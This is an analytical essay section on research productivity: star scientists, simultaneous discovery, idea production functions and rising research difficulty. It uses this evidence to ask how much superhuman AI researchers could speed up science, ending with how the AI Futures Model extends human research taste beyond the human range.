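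Einstein's brain had roughly the same size and structure as other physicists' brains, and he learned from much the same books. Some people argue from this that small differences between minds near his level make large differences in what they can discover. If so, an AI system might improve gradually until it reached that level, then far surpass the whole field after a minor change in its design.

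If ability follows a bell curve, the ablest of a million people is typically only about 0.2 standard deviations ahead of the second ablest, or 3 IQ points. If Einstein discovered several times as much as the next-best physicist, either output rises very steeply with ability at the top or something besides general ability set him apart, perhaps luck or a talent that IQ tests miss. Some critics think he was no better at mathematics than many of his colleagues but excelled at imagining theories that hadn't occurred to them.

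One reply is that evolution never selected humans for abstract physics, which was useless for most of our history, so small changes to a brain could bring large gains because selection had not already favoured them. Developers already train AI systems hard on mathematics and abstract reasoning, so they may have used up the easy gains before a system reaches Einstein's level. This reply is plausible for skills that developers can train directly, but weaker for research taste, because it may take years to tell whether a problem was a good choice, and AI systems may be as poorly adapted to choosing problems as people are.

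Another reply is that Einstein made discoveries that were unusually easy to reach. Far more people do physics now than in 1905, and if a slight edge in ability were enough, we should have seen more Einsteins. Defenders answer that breakthroughs also require a willingness to take risks and doubt accepted theories, which scientific careers may discourage. The lack of a second Einstein fits both explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that anyone of his ability would make comparable discoveries in any era.

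The most damaging reply is that Einstein's lead was relative. A field might have ten problems at each level of difficulty, and its members might have solved everything up to level 100. A newcomer who can reach level 102 would then solve 20 more problems while everyone else solved none. The newcomer would look incomparably better than the others, but could solve only 2 percent more problems. Nothing special happens at level 102, so this removes the reason to expect a sudden jump there. However, a machine that could reach level 110 would still find 100 unsolved problems. The reply therefore doesn't rule out the more modest claim that a mind better than any human's would make many discoveries that humans can't.

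### When several people make the same discovery

Rivals were close behind Einstein on some of his work. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1905, and Marian Smoluchowski published his own theory of Brownian motion in 1906. General relativity is the usual example of a theory that would have taken others much longer.

Different people have often made the same scientific discovery at nearly the same time. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that such discoveries come when a culture has the necessary parts, no matter who assembles them. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 such cases. Two people had made the discovery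 in 179 of them, three in 51 and four in 17.

We can use these counts to estimate how often a discovery would have had no other finder. Suppose many people search independently, so the number who find each result follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events. If the average is one finder per result, we should expect about 60 results with three finders and 15 with four for every 179 with two, which is close to what Merton counted. In this model, if we remove one finder, the chance that nobody else would have made the discovery is e^(−1), or 37 percent.

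This figure is rough. The model predicts fewer than one case with six or more discoverers, while Merton counted eleven, so some discoveries must have been much more likely than others. The lists are also loose about what counts as the same discovery. For example, the people whom Ogburn and Thomas credited with the steamboat did not all build the same machine. Neither list includes discoveries made by only one person, so the lists can't show how common ties are. Merton thought there were more ties than the records show, because scientists often drop a project when someone else publishes first.

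Independent rediscovery can take a long time. About a fifth of Merton's cases fell within a single year, but about a third spanned ten years or more. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900. Almost nobody used Mendel's work in the meantime, so it advanced genetics by far less than 34 years.

Even short delays can matter if they accumulate. Suppose a field has 50 ordinary researchers and one star who is ten times as likely as each of them to make the next discovery, and that together they make 60 discoveries a year, one after another. The star makes ten of them. Without the star, someone else would typically make each of those ten about a week later. But the field would make only 50 discoveries a year, losing one sixth of its speed, which is also the star's share of the credit. After ten years it would be 20 months behind.

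Credit is much less fair when a discovery becomes possible at a definite moment, such as when a new telescope opens, because several groups then finish within weeks of each other. The argument about AI depends more on how typical such discoveries are of science than on the number of ties.

Merton thought that a genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists. He found that Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 discoveries that others, some 30 people in all, also made independently. If Merton was right, enough copies of a merely good AI researcher would do what a brilliant one could. This conflicts with the Q model of Sinatra and colleagues, in which extra papers are a poor substitute for a higher Q when the goal is one outstanding paper.

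Near-simultaneous discoveries also measure only how far the best humans are ahead of one another. Several groups developed CRISPR editing within about a year, so no single group made much difference to the date. A better researcher than any of them might still have shortened the long delay that Amodei points to before CRISPR editing was developed. But some of that time went into finding out how the bacterial system worked, which even a cleverer biologist would have had to do.

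### When a star dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) measured how the sudden deaths of 112 eminent American life scientists affected their coauthors' output. The scientists died at an average age of 57, while still active in research, and came from roughly the top 5 percent of their profession, judged by grants, citations, patents and honours. Azoulay and colleagues matched almost every coauthor with a similar scientist whose eminent collaborator had not died, then compared the two groups' papers, giving more weight to those in highly cited journals.

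The coauthors' output fell by about 8 percent, or about 5 percent excluding papers they wrote with the star. The decline became clear after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing, so grief is an unlikely explanation.

Azoulay and colleagues' estimates imply that output fell by about 17 percent among the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and by about 6 percent among the rest. Coauthors of the most cited stars lost about 11 percent, compared with 3 percent for coauthors of the others, although that difference could be chance. Coauthors did not lose more if they worked at the same institution as the star or had trained under the star. Nor did they lose more if the star had links to the grant panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, as would be expected if stars mainly helped their coauthors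 to get money. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas.

The average star had 47 coauthors on medical faculties, so a 5 percent loss for each adds up to the output of about two and a half coauthors. By the time of death, the average star had published 140 articles and the average coauthor 88, so a star's own output equaled that of roughly one and a half coauthors. This comparison exaggerates the coauthors' loss, since an article by two of them counts twice. Even so, a star's publication record may leave out a large part of what they contributed to the people around them.

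Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at everyone who published on a dead star's topics, not just the star's coauthors. They defined a subfield around each paper the star had led in the last five years of life, using the articles that software at PubMed, a database of medical research, rates as similar in wording and subject. They compared 3,076 subfields of 452 stars who died with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive, and left the stars' own papers out of the counts.

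After a star's death, articles in the subfield by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent and articles by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the articles, so the subfield's total rose by about 5 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The increase among non-collaborators came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Their additional articles were often important, judging by citation rank.

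| Citation rank among all medical articles of the same year | Change in articles by non-collaborators |
| --- | --- |
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Outsiders worked on the subfield's central questions, but they drew on newer ideas and rarely built on the star's papers.

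Stars seem to have kept outsiders away without trying to. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH grant panel and only three edited a journal, so very few could have blocked a newcomer directly. Outsiders arrived mainly in subfields that had lost an especially eminent star, and Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the outsiders had been unwilling to challenge such a person. Fewer came where the star's collaborators still controlled much of the funding.

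These results show that some of a star's output displaces work by others, but not that science gains when a star dies. The outsiders' total output did not rise, because they moved into the subfield from other topics. The subfields that grew most were also those where the star's work had been losing momentum. The median star died at 61, after making most of their discoveries, so the study provides little evidence about what physics would have lost if Einstein had died in 1904.

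### Dismissed and émigré scientists

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including most of Germany's Jewish professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 13.6 percent of their physicists, 13.1 percent of their chemists and 18.3 percent of their mathematicians. Einstein and John von Neumann were among those who left. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) compares the scientists who remained in departments that lost many people with those in departments that lost nobody.

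He found no effect on the output of colleagues in the same department, even when they shared a specialty with the people who had gone. *Peer effects in science* (2011), the published version, reports that even very high-quality scientists made no difference to their local peers. Losing a coauthor of average quality, however, reduced a physicist's output by about 13 percent and a chemist's by 16.5 percent, wherever they worked, and losing a better one reduced it further.

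In the German study, only people who had written with the dismissed scientist in the four years before the dismissal lost output. In the American study of sudden deaths, coauthors who had last written with the star much earlier lost almost as much as recent coauthors. The German losses therefore look more like the effect of losing a working partner, and the American ones more like the effect of losing a source of ideas. Both studies suggest that leading scientists influence others more by collaborating with them than by working in the same building.

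Students did benefit from better professors. *Quality matters* (Waldinger 2010) found that mathematics students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal if their professors' quality was one standard deviation higher. A professor's own publication record does not include this benefit either.

Germany's departments also lost buildings to wartime bombing, so the effects of losing people and facilities can be compared. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, estimates that losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the effect persisted. Losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary. This supports Amodei's view that ingenuity matters more than money, at least for the science of the period. These estimates don't measure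 the loss to science worldwide, because many of the dismissed scientists went on working abroad. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) note in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* that the departments' lasting decline came from weaker appointments afterwards.

Moser and colleagues studied 26 chemistry professors who moved to the United States after Germany and Austria dismissed them. They compared 60 technology classes in which the émigrés patented with 106 in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31 percent in the émigrés' classes relative to the others. Their patenting in the émigrés' classes remained high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

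The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To allow for this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody could have chosen a field with an American career in mind. The estimated effect rose to 71 percent. They attribute the increase to antisemitism, which they say had kept the émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

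The increase came from new inventors, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Americans who were already active in these fields did not become more productive. The émigrés apparently drew people into chemical invention who would otherwise have done something else. The patent data do not show what those people would have done instead, so the gain to American research as a whole is uncertain.

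The effect also looks too large for 26 people to have caused. American inventors took out about 1.37 million patents in the 166 classes between 1920 and 1970. If only a fifth of those were in the émigrés' classes after 1933, a 31 percent increase means about 65,000 extra patents, or about 400 for each of the émigrés' own 157. Part of the increase probably reflects trends that had already begun, since the estimates shrank most when Moser and colleagues adjusted for earlier growth in each class. Younger refugee chemists also worked in the same fields, so the estimate for the 26 professors partly includes the effect of a much larger group.

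George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whose work Moser and colleagues discuss, found by contrast that American mathematicians published less after Soviet émigrés arrived in their fields. This may be because both groups were competing for a fixed number of jobs and journal pages. Academic mathematics, unlike chemical invention, could not expand to take in more people, at least for some years. The effect of adding very able AI researchers would likewise depend on whether laboratories and funding could grow with them.

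### Ordinary contributors

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset claimed in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that science owes much of its progress to mediocre people doing narrow, routine work. Sociologists call this the Ortega hypothesis. If it is right, losing a leading researcher does a field little harm, and the heavy tail in output overstates how much the most productive researchers contribute to scientific progress.

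Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) by looking at whose work physicists cite. The citations went disproportionately to eminent physicists at leading departments, so the Coles concluded that a small minority produces most of what later research uses. They suggested that science might advance as fast with fewer scientists. Azoulay and colleagues rely on this result to justify studying only stars. In 2010, Lutz Bornmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for several branches of science, finding that highly cited papers cite other highly cited papers more often than ordinary papers do.

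Citation tests can refute the claim that scientists draw equally on everyone's work, but they can't show what would happen without the ordinary contributors. Scientists rarely cite the people who maintain instruments, check routine measurements or train students. They may also cite a famous paper for an idea that first appeared in a lesser-known one. And if eminent scientists publish most discoveries only slightly before others would have, they will still collect most of the citations. The arrival of outsiders after a star's death suggests that a field has more potential contributors than one would infer from its citations.

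Ordinary contributors can also hold a star back. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), in *Decoding Teams*, calculated an index of each person's citation impact from their papers or patents, taking account of who their coauthors were. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019), the impact of a team's work depends more on its less cited members than on its most cited ones. It is usually close to the harmonic average of their individual scores:

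team impact = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

where n is the number of members and x₁ to xₙ are their scores. This is the same average that Jones's model of research tasks uses when θ = −1. Two people with scores of 10 and 90 have an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic average of 18.

The formula fits the losses of coauthors in Germany and the United States. A researcher who scores 10 produces work of impact 18 when paired with someone who scores 90, but only 10 when paired with someone who also scores 10. The partner who scores 90 loses four fifths of their usual impact in that collaboration, so strong researchers have a reason to choose each other. Jones and Ahmadpoor found that people tend to team up with others of similar impact in every field of science and patenting.

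Under this formula, one superhuman researcher would add little to an otherwise human team. If three people each score 10 and a machine scores 1,000, the team's impact is about 13. A team of four such machines would have an impact of 1,000. The benefit of a very able AI system would then depend heavily on whether it could do the whole project without human partners.

The harmonic average describes teams that people chose to form, so it may not predict what would happen if someone put a star on a weaker team. A professor may give a minor project to an inexperienced student and keep the best ideas for work with strong colleagues. The student's papers would then have little impact because the project was minor, even if the student did nothing to hold it back. Jones and Ahmadpoor's index predicts the impact of later papers and patents better than earlier measures, but this doesn't show whether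 weaker team members reduce a project's impact or are given less important projects.

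## Why each advance takes more research effort

From the early 1970s, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A decline in designers' ability can't explain an increase that large, so either the remaining problems were harder or something else held the designers back, such as the time it takes to learn the field.

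One researcher's higher output may not speed up a whole field if each advance takes more effort than the last. The essay *Scientific stagnation* counts this rising difficulty among the most plausible reasons to doubt a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress driven by machines. The remaining problems may get harder as fast as the machines get more capable.

### Measuring a field's research productivity

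Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and a generation later it takes 400 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, rather than by counting researchers. At a wage of $100,000, $1 billion counts as 10,000 researchers, even if half the money was spent on microscopes. A field whose experiments have become more expensive therefore seems to employ more researchers. Some of the measured decline in research productivity may reflect costs that greater intelligence would do little to reduce.

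Research productivity fell in almost every case they examined.

| Case | Measure of progress | Average fall in research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US economy since the 1930s | Total factor productivity | 5% a year |
| Computer chips since 1971 | Transistors per chip | 7% |
| Maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat since 1969 | Yield per acre | 3 to 10% |
| New drugs since 1970 | Approvals of new molecules | 3 to 4% |
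| Companies on the US stock market | Growth in sales | about 10% |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Since the 1930s its growth rate has fallen by nearly half while research effort has risen 23-fold, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. At that rate, according to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), research effort has to double every 13 years to offset the fall in research productivity.

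The figures for crops count only research on better seeds. Broader measures of agricultural research give smaller declines in research productivity, and no decline for cotton. The figure for drugs, like a count of papers, does not measure their importance. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved with the number of publications and clinical trials. Research productivity by this measure rose until about the mid-1980s and then fell, so research in a field can become easier for a while.

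The paper probably overstates the decline in research productivity among companies, because companies often join the stock market after an unusually good run, and their growth would tend to slow afterwards even if research were no harder. This selection doesn't affect transistor counts or crop yields. The paper set out to test a prediction of growth models, and Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, attributes its wider fame to the pattern it documents across such different fields.

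### The idea production function

Economists describe this pattern with an equation called the idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and S is research effort. θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because many researchers are pursuing the same results.

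The exponent β (beta) measures how fast progress gets harder as the technology advances. At β = 0, progress gets no harder, and a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage growth rate forever. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve.

If λ is 1, β for chips can be calculated from the growth in A and S. Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, a total increase of about 3 million times. The growth rate stayed the same, so the 18-fold rise in S must have cancelled the fall in A^(−β). That requires 3 million^β = 18, so β is about 0.2.

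Across the whole economy, research productivity fell 5.1 percent a year while technology grew about 1.65 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of 3.1. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) expresses the same result as a λ/β ratio of about 0.32.

### Ten times the effort

Suppose research effort would have grown just fast enough to keep progress steady, and AI systems multiply it by ten from now on. With λ = 1, growth is ten times faster at first, but faster progress also brings the harder problems sooner. Growth returns to its old rate once A^β is ten times what it would otherwise have been, which makes A 10^(1/β) times as high.

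If g is the usual growth rate, after t years A^β is 10 − 9e^(−βgt) times what it would have been without the extra effort. The table shows pace and level relative to their values in the same year without that effort.

| Years of tenfold effort | Economy (β = 3.1): pace | Economy: level | Chips (β = 0.2): pace | Chips: level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 times | 1 | 10 times | 1 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 1.13 | 6.2 | 11 |
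| 10 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5,000 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 55,000 |
| Eventually | 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 100,000 |

Chips seem to gain far more than the economy does, but most of the difference comes from the units. At their usual growth rates, a 2.1-fold gain in the economy's technology represents 45 years of progress, and a 100,000-fold gain in chip density represents 33 years. Having ten times as many transistors does not make a chip ten times as useful. If it made the chip only 16 percent more useful, and progress were measured by usefulness, the β for chips would also be 3.1.

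A lead of several decades is a large effect, and most of it comes early. In the economy's case, the first ten years of tenfold research effort produce about 40 years of progress. Keeping up the initial pace is much harder. Suppose that progress in biology gets harder as fast as progress in the economy's technology does, and that AI sustains the tenfold pace Amodei expects in biology. Ten years at that pace would produce 90 extra years of progress, after which further progress would be about 100 times as hard as it would have been. Maintaining the tenfold pace would then take about 1,000 times the usual research effort.

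Effort could conceivably rise that much. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI systems able to improve their own software might increase research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Progress could also stop much sooner than the equation suggests, because the equation doesn't include physical limits, such as the fact that transistors can't be smaller than atoms.

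### What the estimates assume

*Estimating Idea Production* argues that Bloom and colleagues' data do not show that λ is 1, or even well above zero. If λ were close to zero, extra researchers would add almost nothing at any time, and steady growth despite a larger workforce would not show that ideas had become harder to find. The paper says that the case for a high λ therefore needs other support. There is some reason to think λ is high, since a λ near zero would mean that a field could dismiss most of its researchers and hardly slow down, which few people would expect.

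If λ is moderate, better AI researchers are worth considerably more than extra copies of existing ones. When growth is steady, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 0.5 implies a β of about 1.55 for the economy. With these values, having ten times as many researchers multiplies growth by 3.2 at first and eventually raises technology to 2.1 times the level it would otherwise have reached. Making each researcher ten times as productive, with no more duplication than before, multiplies growth by 10 at first and eventually raises technology to 4.4 times that level.

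Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises another objection, asking why constant percentage growth should be the standard for whether research has become harder. A chip researcher now adds some 165,000 times as many transistors to each chip as in 1971, because the same percentage improvement means far more transistors. But in the economy, where β is above 1, research has become harder even when measured by absolute gains. Technology there has risen a little over threefold since the 1930s, and the absolute gain per researcher has fallen to about a twelfth.

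Ideas can get harder to find even as people get better at finding them. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that growth has mostly accelerated over the long run of history, so people's improvement at finding ideas has usually outweighed the increasing difficulty. Much of that improvement came from larger populations and more research. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones, one of Bloom's coauthors, argues that American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years, partly because people became more educated and a rising share of them did research. He warns that these gains can't continue indefinitely, since both education levels and the share of people doing research have limits. If research effort eventually grew only as fast as a population growing 1 percent a year, the ratio of 0.32 would imply technological growth of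 only about 0.3 percent a year.

### Harder to find or harder to sell

Economic growth is an indirect measure of ideas, because a good idea adds to growth only when companies put it to use. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore measure separately how many patents American companies get from their research spending and how much their productivity grows when they patent more.

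Over the last four decades, patents per unit of research spending have risen on average, and companies whose patenting grows faster still have faster productivity growth, by about as much as before. But the growth that remains after Fort and colleagues account for patents has declined. Suppose a company's productivity used to grow 2 percent a year, with one point coming from its inventions and one from other sources, and now grows 1 percent because the other sources no longer contribute. Dividing total growth by research effort would make its researchers look half as productive, although their inventions still add one point.

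Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. The distinction matters for AI policy. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, an economy needs more and better researchers, and AI could supply them. If Fort and colleagues are right, a large increase in discoveries might add much less to growth than their number suggests.

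But patents are an uncertain measure of ideas. A company can split one invention into three patents, and changes in the law can make patenting more attractive. The 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* partly addresses this concern, since it found little evidence of a long-term decline in high-quality patenting common to all firms. The challenge is also much stronger for the economy than for individual technologies. Slow adoption by companies could explain why more research hasn't raised growth, but not why doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many people as it once did.

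### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported a different kind of decline in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They wanted to know whether a new paper replaces the work it builds on. If it does, later authors should cite the paper without citing its references. The disruption index is

(a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, b the number that cite both it and its references, and c the number that cite only its references. A paper with a = 8, b = 2 and c = 20 scores 0.2. The highest possible score is 1 and the lowest is −1.

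Across 45 million papers, the average disruptiveness score fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. The average for patents fell similarly from 1980. However, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the number of less disruptive ones grew, which lowered the average.

Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the decline to errors in the databases. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Old papers lack recorded references much more often than new ones. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that a substantial decline remains after they allow for missing references.

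Longer reference lists also tend to lower a paper's score, even if the paper is just as original, because later authors are more likely to cite at least one of 50 references than one of 10. The index is therefore weak evidence that science has slowed. Even a real fall would not show how much effort an advance takes, since a discovery that confirms and extends earlier work can be worth as much as one that replaces it.

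### The burden of knowledge

Newton could learn most of the mathematics of his day in a few years, but a student now needs longer than that to reach the frontier of a single branch. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones argues that progress causes this, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying longer, specialising more narrowly, or working in larger teams.

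Among American inventors, he found all three. The age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, inventors switched fields less often, and teams grew. Longer education alone explains little of the 41-fold fall in research productivity, because inventors who work until 65 lose only an eighth of their working lives if they start at 30 instead of 25. If the burden of knowledge explains much of the fall, it must do so mostly through specialisation and teamwork. A narrow specialist may never see that a method from another field would solve the problem, and members of a large team spend much of their time explaining things to each other.

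An AI system could escape much of this burden. Its developers can train it once and then copy it, without having to educate each copy separately. A system that knows both chemistry and statistics well doesn't need to find a collaborator, and it avoids the losses that Jones and Ahmadpoor found in teams with a weak member. Even a system that reasoned no better than an average scientist might find many connections that specialists had missed, if it knew every field. A burst of such discoveries would be evidence of the returns to breadth of knowledge, and it could end once the system had worked through the easy connections.

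Scientists know many things that nobody writes down, such as how to keep an unreliable instrument working or which published results other laboratories have failed to repeat. A system that had read everything would still have to learn these some other way, so some of the burden of learning would remain.

### Less able researchers

As the number of researchers grows, new recruits may have less talent for research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this explains a substantial part of the decline in research productivity. In their model, people choose between research and other work based on what they could earn in each. Those with the greatest advantage in research enter first, so each expansion draws in people who are less able than the average existing researcher. Ekerdt and Wu infer from the distribution of earnings that researchers'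 average ability has fallen substantially.

Test scores are consistent with this. Ekerdt and Wu compared armed forces aptitude test scores from two groups of young Americans, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more widely spread scores. People in other occupations showed no such change.

Patents show a similar pattern. Ekerdt and Wu grouped inventors by the decade of their first patent and counted citations to each inventor's patents from the first ten years of their career.

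| Decade of first patent | Citations compared with inventors who began in the 1980s |
| --- | --- |
| 1990s | 13% fewer |
| 2000s | 29% fewer |
| 2010s | 42% fewer |

These figures adjust for the year, the type of technology and the number of coauthors. They don't prove that later inventors were less able. Ekerdt and Wu concede that the data can't fully separate ability from experience, and that a growing burden of knowledge could produce some of the same pattern.

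Weaker recruits can explain much of the decline in output per researcher only if ability matters a great deal in research. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve, that only the most able people become researchers, and that their share of the population doubles from 1 to 2 percent. If each SD of ability multiplies output by 1.6, the highest figure that test scores support, average output falls by only 11 percent. If each SD multiplies it by 3.7, average output falls by 26 percent. Someone who blames weaker recruits for much of the decline should therefore expect large gains from more able researchers, including artificial ones. A company that copied its best AI system could also add researchers without lowering their average ability, because every copy would be equally able.

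Selection also affects the forecast for a tenfold increase in research effort. If researchers' average ability had halved since the 1930s, effective research effort would have risen about 12-fold rather than 23-fold. The economy's β would then be about 2.5 rather than 3.1, and a tenfold increase in effort would eventually raise technology 2.5-fold. Ekerdt and Wu call the effect transitional because average ability stops falling once researchers' share of the workforce stops growing.

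Charles Jones asks how many Einsteins the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. Opening research to people in these groups enlarges the workforce without lowering the average ability of researchers, and may even raise it.

### Easy ideas run out

The most familiar explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) models this as a search. Each attempt produces a technique of random quality, and only a technique better than the best one so far counts as an advance. As the best technique improves, fewer attempts beat it. If the quality of techniques follows a power law with exponent k, doubling the quality of the best technique cuts the chance of beating it by a factor of 2^k. The model then gives the idea production function with λ = 1 and β =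 k.

When β is 3.1, each doubling of the technology level makes the next advance 8.6 times as hard to find. A machine that only made more attempts would face the same falling odds as everyone else, so ten times as many attempts would multiply the technology level by about 2.1.

New ideas also create opportunities because researchers can combine them. With 20 ingredients there are about a million possible combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) shows that progress can still be hard if the quality of combinations has a thin tail, meaning that exceptionally good ones are very rare. For example, if quality follows an exponential distribution, the best of a million combinations is about 14 times as good as the average, and the best of a trillion is about 28 times as good. Trying a million times as many combinations only doubles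 the quality of the best one. This is another reason to value good judgement over a larger number of attempts.

### Large differences between researchers in a slowing field

Falling research productivity is consistent with steep returns to ability. The decline reflects similar researchers achieving less as problems get harder, while the heavy tail reflects differences among researchers working on the same problems. One better scientist could therefore matter a lot even if thousands of extra scientists barely keep progress steady.

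Large differences in researchers' productivity and the rising effort needed for each advance can come from the same source. In Kortum's model with β = 3.1, a researcher whose ideas are typically twice as good as a colleague's makes 8.6 times as many advances from the same number of attempts. If the technology then doubles, everyone's rate of discovery falls 8.6-fold. The better researcher now makes only as many advances as the colleague used to, but the ratio between them is still 8.6. That ratio would be 2 at a β of 1 and 64 at a β of 6, so the same advantage in the quality of ideas produces a larger difference in output in fields that get harder faster.

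A field's lasting gain from better researchers is much smaller than the productivity gap between individuals. In this model, if every researcher had ideas twice as good, the field would at first advance 8.6 times as fast, but its technology would eventually settle at only twice the level it would otherwise have reached. Ideas three times as good would be enough to produce the 29-fold gap that Bertolotti and colleagues estimated between very productive and unproductive professors. Replacing all of a field's unproductive professors with very productive ones would therefore eventually raise its technology to only three times the level it would otherwise have reached.

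These results depend on the power law. If the quality of ideas has a thin tail instead, ability matters more as a field matures. For example, if quality follows an exponential distribution, one researcher's ideas might be 10 percent better on average than a colleague's. When the best existing idea is ten times as good as the colleague's average one, the better researcher makes 2.5 times as many advances. When it is 20 times as good, the ratio is 6.2. A superhuman researcher would then have its greatest advantage in the fields where people had almost stopped making progress.

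If the quality of ideas has an upper limit, a researcher would eventually run out of things to improve. No heat engine can exceed the efficiency that thermodynamics allows, so once engineers have built one that reaches 95 percent of that limit, even a perfect successor could be only about 5 percent more efficient.

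## How forecasts extend the human range to superhuman skill

Forecasters have to extend a curve beyond the human data to estimate what a researcher 6 standard deviations (SD) above the median would achieve. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, does this in its AI Futures Model of December 2025, which it revised during 2026. The group uses the model to forecast when AI systems will take over coding at a leading AI company and how fast they will improve after that.

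### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

In the model, a company's research effort is the rate at which it can run experiments multiplied by its research taste. Taste includes both choosing experiments and learning from their results. A researcher with a taste of 2 gets twice as much out of each experiment as one with a taste of 1.

Human taste is log-normal in the model. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.5.

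A 3.7-fold spread is modest. By Bertolotti and colleagues' estimates, a professor 3.1 SD above the median is at most about 56 times as productive as the median professor, but that figure covers everything that makes a professor productive. Sinatra's physicists are a closer comparison, because Q measures impact per paper much as taste measures value per experiment. A physicist 3.1 SD above the median in Q gets about 4.1 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist. The similarity between 4.1 and 3.7 may be a coincidence, since Q also reflects a physicist's field and university, but 3.7 is at least roughly consistent with data on real careers.

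Above the human range, the model keeps multiplying taste by roughly the same factor for each SD. A system at 6 SD has a taste of 13, and one at 9 SD has a taste of 45. The project uses such distances to define its milestones. Its "superintelligent AI researcher" is twice as far above a company's best researcher as that researcher is above the median. If the best researcher is at 3.1 SD, the milestone is at 9.3 SD, where taste is 3.7³, or about 51.

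One reader, who had discussed the model with its developers, questioned whether someone 9 SD above the median would find ideas 50 times better. The developers replied that the model has an upper limit on taste, so each SD adds less as a system approaches that limit. They consider a constant factor per SD a good approximation around the human range, and cited a survey with 12 respondents.

The survey analysis divides the gain in taste per SD between the 90th percentile and the top by the gain per SD between the median and the top. If extra ability mattered less near the top, this ratio would be below 1. The median ratio was 1.01 assuming respondents had a group of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 assuming a group of 100. Overall, respondents saw no clear drop in the gain per SD near the top of the human range. The developers advised treating the result with great caution.

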